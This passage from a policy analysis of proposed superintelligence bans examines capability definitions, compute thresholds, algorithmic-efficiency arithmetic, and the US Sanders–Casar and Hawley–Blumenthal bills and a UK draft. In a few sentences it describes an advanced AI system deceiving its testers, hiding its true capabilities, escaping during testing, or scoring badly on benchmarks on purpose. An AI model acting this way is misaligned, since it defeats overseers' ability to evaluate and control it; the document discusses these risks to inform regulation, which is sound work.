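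Supporters can also defend punishing people before any harm occurs. If a loss of control would be permanent, a law that applied only afterwards would be useless. Governments ban the possession of nerve agents without waiting for someone to release one, and the sponsors compare their penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The comparison with nerve agents has a weakness, though, because a chemist can identify a nerve agent with a repeatable test, and no such test exists for the capacity to greatly accelerate research.

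Schlangen is right about what the bill would cover. The hacking trait alone probably covers the leading models. What the research trait covers depends on what "automate" means. If automating part of the process is enough, it covers software that adjusts a model's training settings, which researchers have used for years. If a system has to automate the whole process, the trait probably covers none yet, since OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind Astra. If the trait of deceiving humans is as broad as Roll Call's summary of it, it would even cover a poker program that bluffs.

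This doesn't refute the case for a ban. Someone who thinks today's hacking agents are already too dangerous may want the bill because it covers them. But that person wants more than a ban on superintelligence, and politicians who promise to leave ordinary AI alone should explain which existing products would have to change. Some people who share the sponsors' fears don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

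A narrower bill could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number, such as Anthropic's warning threshold of two years of progress in one year. Even a number would cause disputes, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's assessment in August showed.

### Uneven abilities, worn-out tests and late discoveries

Any definition based on "most domains" depends on how a court divides up human work. Suppose a model surpasses people in programming, mathematics and translation, but not in law or management. It leads in three of five fields, a majority. If the court treats programming and mathematics as one field, the model leads in two of four, which is only half. Prosecutors would argue for the first count and the company's lawyers for the second, though neither measures how dangerous the model is.

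Unevenness also creates a way around the stricter definitions. A model that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and AI research could be disastrous and still fall outside the Statement if it was bad at teaching children or judging poetry. A developer could leave such gaps on purpose. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which appears in both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Sanders–Casar summary, would close part of this loophole, because a company could not escape the definition by switching off an ability it could switch on again. The phrase would also make testing harder, because examiners would have to find out what a model could do with better tools, more time to reason or some further training.

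Combining several conditions multiplies the errors. Imagine tests that wrongly find a trait in 10% of harmless systems. If any one of six traits makes a system illegal, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless system fails at least one test is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

If a system is illegal only when it has all three of the Hawley–Blumenthal characteristics, and each test independently misses a trait 10% of the time, a system with all three would escape the ban in about 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). A definition that requires every trait will therefore miss some dangerous systems, but one that requires only one trait will ban many harmless ones. Better tests reduce both errors, but tests of advanced AI have tended to become less useful over time.

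METR's January tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they could not have been used to enforce a legal limit of 100 hours. A ban would also depend on the success rate chosen, a detail most legislators would never notice. A one-hour limit would have banned Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success but allowed it at 80%. If Congress wrote a particular benchmark into law, companies would also have a strong reason to score badly on it. Regulators could update the tests without a new law, and the UK bill would let ministers prescribe evaluation methods and thresholds, though these would serve only as evidence, not proof.

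The most serious problem is that a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until training is over, and by then the forbidden system exists. If the danger comes from the system itself, it may be able to deceive its testers or escape during testing. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, government testers should look for deceptive behaviours, including a system hiding its "true capabilities and objectives", but a system that hides them well will pass.

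The UK bill deals with this partly by punishing recklessness. A developer would be reckless to go ahead despite a substantial risk of creating superintelligence if a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. Ministers would also have to prescribe precautions, including filtering the training data and not rewarding forbidden skills during training. A court could check whether a developer took those steps without proof of what the finished model can do. But the court would presume a substantial risk once the work had materially improved one of the precursor skills, and a developer might learn of that improvement only by testing the finished model.

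Defining the forbidden system by its capabilities can make the purpose of a ban clear, guide regulators and help a court decide what to do with an existing model. But developers cannot use such a definition to determine whether they may start a training run. For that, the law needs something they can measure beforehand, and the main candidate is the amount of computing power the run will use.

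## Setting a limit on computing power

Computing power can be measured in advance and is hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and governments can trace who buys them. Computing power is also a rough guide to capability, since with a given training method more computation usually produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but because nobody can predict it reliably, they regard a limit on computing power as a substitute.

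Arms-control treaties have often set numerical limits too. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits below what its members' navies already had, so they had to scrap dozens of warships. But the same amount of computation produces a better model every year as training methods improve, whereas a 150-kiloton bomb is no more destructive now than it was in 1974.

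### Estimating a training run

For the language models in use today, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. To predict one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

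Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a new run of that size, but the run would fall below the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when only the parameters in use are counted and 6 × 10²⁵ when all of them are. The smaller number is correct because it counts the operations the chips perform, but a careless legal definition could use the larger one and wrongly put the model over a limit.

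An inspector can check the developer's figure against the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × seconds.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips roughly as fast as an H100. At full speed, the chips would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so DeepSeek used about a third of their capacity, which is normal. If it had declared a tenth as much computation, an inspector would have had good reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

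### The limits and what they trigger

Proposed and existing limits range from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the consequences of crossing them also vary widely. Scher and colleagues state some of their limits in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

| Law or proposal | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run and can monitor it |
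| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a monitored site |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eight of the best chips of 2024 | An international authority must monitor them |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
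| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | Development pauses until federal rules exist |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must join federal testing before release |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents |
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running | Prohibited |

The Standard reported the Sanders–Casar limit in its account of the House bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar released earlier in September included no number. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the new department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call. The EU uses the same computing threshold to decide which models need extra safety work, but it lets developers continue building them.

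The choice of threshold also determines which developers are affected. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its rated speed, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.7 million, 10²⁵ about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $170 million. MIRI's prohibition would therefore affect universities and small start-ups, while the 10²⁶ limits affect only companies that can spend well over $100 million on a single run. The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

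Scher and colleagues call their proposed limits guesses that need further study. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because a low limit leaves a safety margin as methods improve. They expect models trained with 2025 algorithms and less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe.

A limit on electricity would be cruder. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a bill from March 2026 that would ban building new AI data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The ban would also cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. The 20-megawatt limit alone would not stop frontier training. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000. At 40% of their rated speed,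 they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks.

### Known models against the limits

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so several of these figures are estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI's 10²⁴ | Sanders–Casar and EU, 10²⁵ | Hawley–Blumenthal and SB 53, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Below | Below | Below |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
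| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 6 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using these models but would stop developers from training new ones at that scale.

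A low limit could block useful research. Biologists use ESM3 to design proteins, which is close to the kind of medical research that most campaigners want to protect, yet training it took slightly more computing power than MIRI's limit allows. The treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, so a training run like ESM3's could go ahead with permission. But an official would then have to decide whether a model is narrow, and a numerical limit was meant to avoid such judgements.

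GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, illustrate the opposite problem. Gpt-oss-120B took about a quarter as much training compute as GPT-4 but does much better on tests of mathematics and programming, partly because it reasons at length before answering. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped GPT-4 but allowed gpt-oss-120B. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues more generally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to reduce risk reliably.

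Hooker is right that regulators can't judge how dangerous a model is from its compute. But a ban meant to keep every developer well away from the frontier can tolerate more error than she allows. Its limit only has to be low enough that no model below it is dangerous, though a lower limit also stops developers from building a larger number of harmless models.

### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's training limits depend on its chip limit. Nobody can count the operations on chips that inspectors don't monitor, so the treaty caps unmonitored clusters at a size that should make an illegal training run take too long to be worth trying. The cap is equivalent to sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

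At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% use, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Training compute | 8 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 5 weeks | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 99 years | 50 years |

The cap works well for the main prohibition, since few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for five years to produce a model that would be outdated by the time it was finished. It works badly for the lower limits, because somebody with sixteen H100s could cross the reporting line in under three weeks without an inspector seeing the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week, which is right if the chips run at their full rated speed.

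Crossing that line secretly may not do much harm, because Scher and colleagues consider models of that size innocuous so far. The limit on further training is a bigger worry, because six months is a practical length for a secret project, which could start from a powerful model that anyone can download. To stretch those six months to five years, the treaty would have to cap unmonitored clusters at one or two H100s, which would require inspecting a great many university laboratories.

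Less precise arithmetic shortens all these times. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the treaty's counting rule gives both equal weight, so sixteen chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half years. A group could also split the work among sixty sixteen-chip clusters at different sites, each legal by itself, and finish in about a month if the clusters could exchange data fast enough. Under the treaty, these would count as one cluster because they work on the same task, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

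In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to keep nine of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, but it is unclear which chip they mean. If they mean the H100, the eight chips allowed are half of MIRI's limit. If they mean the B200, which Nvidia began shipping at the end of that year, eight chips equal about 18 H100s, slightly more than MIRI's limit.

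### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

If better algorithms cut the computation required for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the legal limit is worth

limit × *g*^*t*

in terms of today's methods. At 3 times a year, a fixed limit is worth 27 times as much after three years. At 6 times a year, it is worth 216 times as much. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Sanders–Casar pause would not cover, would then match one that takes 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. That is more than Aguirre's cap, the highest in the table.

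*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It compared hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 by how well they predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency might now be improving faster, by a factor of around 4 a year, compared with about 1.7 in earlier work. The 1.7 figure matches the study of image classifiers behind Cotra's forecast.

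| Estimate | Gain per year | Fixed limit worth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 5 times as much |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 95% interval | 1.8 to 5.3 times | 6 to 147 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 64 times |
| Faster case | 6 times | 216 times |

Scher and colleagues round the central estimate up to 3, as did Crox's review. A factor of 6 is just above the top of the interval, but it isn't far-fetched if AI systems are speeding up AI research. The doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic was in test scores, not efficiency, but if methods improved twice as fast everywhere, each year would bring two years of gains. An annual factor of 3 would become 9, and after three years the computing power allowed under a fixed limit could do what takes 729 times as much at the start.

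There is also evidence that a low limit would weaken more slowly than a high one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of important innovations on small models and a literature search for others. Together, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold improvement, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. So small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. If that is still true, MIRI's limit would last longer than one set at 10²⁶. But the evidence ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, a method that has helped smaller models a great deal.

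Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer by itself cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A single paper could make a limit obsolete before regulators next met, whereas a steady decline would give them time to notice that it had become too loose.

### Abilities that a training limit misses

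Post-training is further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that can hold a conversation, reason or use tools. It can add a lot of ability with little computation. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and reported that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is only about 2% of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit, although R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming.

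MIRI addresses this case with a separate limit of 10²³ on further training of any model that existed before the treaty, since governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded but can try to stop large modifications. R1's extra training used about twice the limit, so the treaty would have prohibited it. If training became 3 times more efficient each year, the same training would fit under the limit within about eight months.

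Other laws count the computation used in post-training toward a model's total. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original run, and the EU also counts computation spent generating artificial training data. According to The Standard, the Sanders–Casar pause would bar anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system. That would close the post-training gap for the largest models, but unless the bill makes an exception, it would also prevent a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw.

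Distillation is harder to limit. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's skill without repeating its training. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples written mostly by R1, which it used to train several smaller models. Suppose that each example had 5,000 tokens and that a 32-billion-parameter model went through all of them twice. By the formula, that takes

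6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could finish a distillation run in three days, and under MIRI's treaty nobody would have to report it. Distillation spreads existing ability much more easily than it creates new ability, so it should do limited damage to a ban that stops anyone from training a more capable teacher model. The damage would be greater if the ban exempted military laboratories or approved companies, because leaked answers from their models might be enough to copy much of what those models can do.

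A model can also get better results by doing more work when people use it. It can reason for longer or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, and a company can run thousands of copies together. None of this counts as training. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty concentrates on training and that controlling use would take more invasive measures. They therefore want to stop training before anyone produces a system that could cause a catastrophe when run. They also say the shift towards reasoning models is one reason the treaty might work less well if governments adopt it late.

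Aguirre's speed cap is the only limit in the table that directly targets the use of AI systems. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow one system to run on about 100,000 H100s at full speed. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals the computing power of 100,000 human brains, so the cap would rule out only the most extreme concentrations of computing power.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't make clear whether the computing power used to run a model counts toward its threshold. It covers systems "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations, but it defines computing power to include the resources that "deploy, and run" a model. A court would probably decide that only training counts, because the word "trained" would otherwise mean little. Congress could remove the doubt by fixing the definition.

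### Keeping a limit useful

A regulator could lower the limit as methods improve, but would have to divide it by *g* every year to keep the most capable legal model at the same level. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the limit annually, so with gains of 3 times a year it would be at most three times too high before each revision. The Hawley–Blumenthal process would be slower, because any new definition the secretary of energy proposed would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. At the same rate of gains, three years of deadlock would leave the limit 27 times too high.

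Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This is the fastest of the three procedures, but either country could refuse to keep a reduction that hurt its own companies.

Lowering the limit cannot work forever. If training efficiency triples each year, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the limit would have to be about 5 × 10²¹ by then, and regulators would be prohibiting runs that nobody has to report today. With yearly tripling, the cap of sixteen H100 chips would also have to shrink to about 0.6 of a chip after three years, so inspectors would have to monitor everyone who owns even one H100. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer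 computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to limit research too. Treaty members would ban work on more capable general-purpose methods, and large training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would read the training code to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think limiting research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even a partly successful restriction would help. If it cut the annual gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, then after ten years the computing power allowed under a fixed limit could do what takes 58 times as much today, instead of 59,000 times as much.

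A compute limit may also slow research by itself. If the most valuable innovations help mainly in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, researchers who can't train large models will find it harder to recognise them. But the limit on research has a serious drawback. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually makes a translation program cheaper too, so the ban would hold back ordinary AI and the electricity savings from better methods. It also comes close to banning ideas, which is far harder to justify than restricting the use of large numbers of chips. And it would have to cover AI systems that do research, because these could replace many of the researchers inspectors monitor.

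Capability tests can act as a second trigger. They would catch a model whose developer stopped training just short of the limit, or a small model that a new method made unexpectedly strong. The European Commission can already apply its stricter rules to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer above that line can argue that the rules should not apply to its model. The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill serve a similar purpose.

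Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use the examination to decide what the developer must do. This is sensible for licensing, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork or a model that needs repair. It is a weaker plan if a single mistake could be permanent, because regulators would examine the model only after it had been trained.

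MIRI's treaty uses both methods for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors approve each run before it starts, can demand copies of the model during training, and can have the run paused if they see worrying abilities. This gives them a chance to notice that training methods have improved before the limit becomes too loose, provided that models in that range are still too weak to hide their abilities.

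## Writing the ban into national law

Besides defining the systems it bans, a statute has to establish whom it binds, which acts it forbids, and what a defendant must have known or intended. It also has to set penalties, deal with the models that companies already own, and give somebody the power to decide doubtful cases. A bad choice on any of these can defeat the ban. For example, a law that punished only intentional violations would not cover a developer who built a superintelligent system by accident, the outcome many supporters fear most.

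Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists the acts it would forbid. In Britain, Sobel presented his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Campaigners wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The table is based on their published draft, and the bill before Parliament may differ in places.

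| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | ControlAI's draft of the British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any person or entity | Anyone who does a substantial part of the work in the UK, including the government |
| Forbidden acts | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Developing it or helping to, deploying or operating it, and automating AI research |
| State of mind | Recklessness is enough for prison | Recklessness is enough for development; the other acts must be intentional |
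| Who decides | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The home secretary |
| Longest sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | Dissolution and loss of assets | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

### The American bill

The American bill also forbids acquiring a superintelligent system, so a company couldn't get around the ban by buying one from a foreign developer. It is less clear whether the armed forces could build one. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the ban applies to any "person or entity", and American courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. If "entity" doesn't include federal agencies either, the Pentagon could continue work that private laboratories had to stop.

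For AI systems short of superintelligence, the bill would first pause development and then license it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the bill's computing threshold, or release one that was already finished. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or market such systems.

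The pause could last much longer than its sponsors intend, because hardly any government department is fully staffed. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, but it had no confirmed director until July 2013 because senators who disliked the bureau blocked the nominee. If the same thing happened to a Department of Artificial Intelligence, the people who blocked the nominee would prolong a pause they opposed by years. A hostile president could also leave the department empty and tell prosecutors to ignore violations. Congress could avoid much of this by letting an existing agency issue temporary rules until the department was ready.

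The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This power matters for current models too, because the sponsors themselves attribute some of the forbidden traits to AI already in use, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) points out. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could punish people for continuing to run such a model after the ban, but not for having trained it beforehand.

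Owners would probably demand compensation for a model they had to switch off. A Kansas brewer made a similar demand after his state banned alcohol, since his brewery had been legal when he built it. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1887 because Kansas had stopped a use it considered harmful, rather than taking the brewery for public use. The Court has become more protective of property owners since then, but the precedent still favours the government.

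The prison terms are mainly for people in charge. Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could get up to 20 years for reckless violations. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. An executive who went ahead after a warning from the company's safety staff would be at serious risk of conviction, but one who never consulted them might not be. The bill therefore needs compulsory testing, so that executives cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant.

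The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A fine might not deter a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, because the company might treat even an enormous fine as a business expense.

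Courts can't easily undo the dissolution of a company if its conviction is later overturned. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then nearly all of the firm's 28,000 American employees were gone. Dissolving Google or Microsoft would also disrupt email and cloud services that hospitals and governments depend on, so prosecutors might never ask for it, and companies would know that. Forcing a company to give up its AI business would be a more credible threat.

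### The British bill

ControlAI's draft would control what it calls "precursors", so as to stop the work well before anyone reaches superintelligence. Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and ministers would have to list computing power as one. Precursor skills are abilities such as hacking and manipulation. Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build, and ministers would have to list automated AI research among them.

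The home secretary could require large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers. Every supplier would have to report customers it suspected of using computing power to break the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving the listed skills. Automated AI research would itself be a crime, with the same possible life sentence as building superintelligence. That makes sense if automated research is the most likely route to superintelligence, but someone could then go to prison for life for work that had not yet produced a dangerous system.

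The draft also makes recklessness easier to prove than English criminal law usually does. Since a 2003 House of Lords ruling, prosecutors have generally had to show that the defendant was aware of the risk. Under the draft's reasonable-person test, a developer who gave the risk too little thought could also be guilty. Supporters may well want this, since excusing developers who never consider the danger would give them a reason not to consider it. English law allows life sentences for gross negligence, but only when somebody has died.

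Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to do good, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the forbidden work was only a side project of other research. An employee who took part in an offence would be as guilty as the person who ordered it, unless the employee could show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing so, and took every reasonable step to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority only in sentencing.

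A company with a turnover of £50 billion could face a fine of £5 billion, plus about £7 million for each day it continued the offence. Because the fine depends on the convicted company's turnover, a case against a British subsidiary might bring in far less than one against its American parent. After a conviction, the court would have to order the company to destroy the models, data, code and hardware involved, including backups, except for anything investigators needed as evidence.

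The draft is more lenient toward existing models than the American bill. Owning or running a model with precursor skills would not be a crime unless the model counted as superintelligent. The home secretary could still issue an emergency direction against a model whose skills threatened national security, even if its developer had obeyed the law. Each direction would last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. Companies would have no special right of appeal, so they would have to ask the ordinary courts to review the decision.

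Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting its developer watch. They could forbid the developer from keeping a record of the tests, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass them. The home secretary could delegate enforcement to another public body, and AISI would be an obvious choice because it already tests frontier models. Ministers would review the scientific case for the precautions at least every six months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months, so the regulator would need staff who follow the technology continuously.

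The text has two problems that a parliamentary committee could fix quickly. The act would take effect three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to set up protections for whistleblowers and for developers who report their own accidents. For up to three months, a developer could face a life sentence with no safe way to report a mistake. The clause that sets the penalty for ignoring the required precautions also refers to the wrong subsection, so a court might conclude that it sets no penalty.

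A British law can do little about a training run in Texas. The draft covers work if a substantial part of it is done in the United Kingdom, which would probably include a London team directing a training run abroad, but it exempts work done wholly elsewhere. It therefore requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide treaty, convene at least two ministerial meetings a year on the risks, and report annually to Parliament on progress. No court could order other countries to sign, and a reluctant government could fulfil most of these duties just by holding meetings. The draft also requires the government to publish its negotiating objectives, and this duty would be harder to evade because MPs could compare the results with the objectives.

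### Whether the bans would survive in court

The vagueness objection is strongest against the precursor clause in Sanders's American bill, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a sentencing law that increased the punishment for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. A prosecutor under the bill would have to argue that an existing model could lead to a hypothetical superintelligent one, with no agreed way to measure how close the existing model is to superintelligence.

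The sponsors have two good replies, however. In the same case, the Court distinguished that law from ordinary laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did, and here the jury could examine an actual model. The Court has also been more tolerant of imprecise rules when the offence requires a guilty state of mind, or when businesses can ask an agency what a rule means before they act. The bill's recklessness requirement would help show a guilty state of mind, and its system of approvals could give businesses a way to ask, though during the pause there might be no department to answer them. A published list of tests and thresholds would protect the law much better than either reply.

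British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do. Vagueness in the British ban would therefore be more likely to make juries reluctant to convict than to invalidate the law.

Criminalising research is a more serious problem, because some of the forbidden research makes AI safer. Alignment researchers sometimes train a model to deceive or hack to study how to detect this behaviour. The British draft has no exemption for them. A court judging whether somebody was reckless would also give no credit for extra precautions meant to control a superintelligent system instead of preventing one. The draft requires ministers to explain why their precautions restrict no more than the danger warrants, and to keep the burden on developers proportionate. But those duties limit only the detailed regulations,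 not the main offence.

The drafters could borrow from the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but lets countries keep small quantities of dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes. A laboratory could similarly get a permit to study deception in a small model under supervision. Companies would try to describe ordinary development as safety research, so the permit would have to limit the model's size as well as the stated purpose.

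The free-speech objection is that a model consists of code and numbers, so banning its production censors expression. American appeals courts have ruled that the First Amendment protects computer code. But in 2001 one upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the government was regulating what the program did rather than what it expressed. A ban on running thousands of chips to train a dangerous model would probably survive for the same reason. A ban on publishing a better training method would be much harder to defend, since a paper communicates ideas to people. So a compute limit is legally safer than the limits on research that MIRI thinks a lasting ban needs.

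The British draft addresses part of this problem. Under it, a model's ability to change people's opinions would not count as manipulation if the European Convention on Human Rights protects what those people then express. This would protect ordinary political argument with a chatbot, but not a researcher who publishes a method.

### Prospects in Washington

Both American bills were still in committee in November, the Senate bill in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill in Oversight and Government Reform. When they were introduced, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The same article named employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the supporters of Sanders's bill. Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress meets, and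 TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January.

Sanders may find more support in the new Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original sponsor, wants the ban and the pause at the top of her party's agenda on the first day. Sanders also cites the success of local measures against new data centres. Voters passed 46 of 47, according to Giella in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, but Landes puts the figure at about 33 of roughly 45. Either way, the results are weak evidence of how voters view superintelligence, because residents mostly worried about electricity bills,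 noise and strain on local infrastructure.

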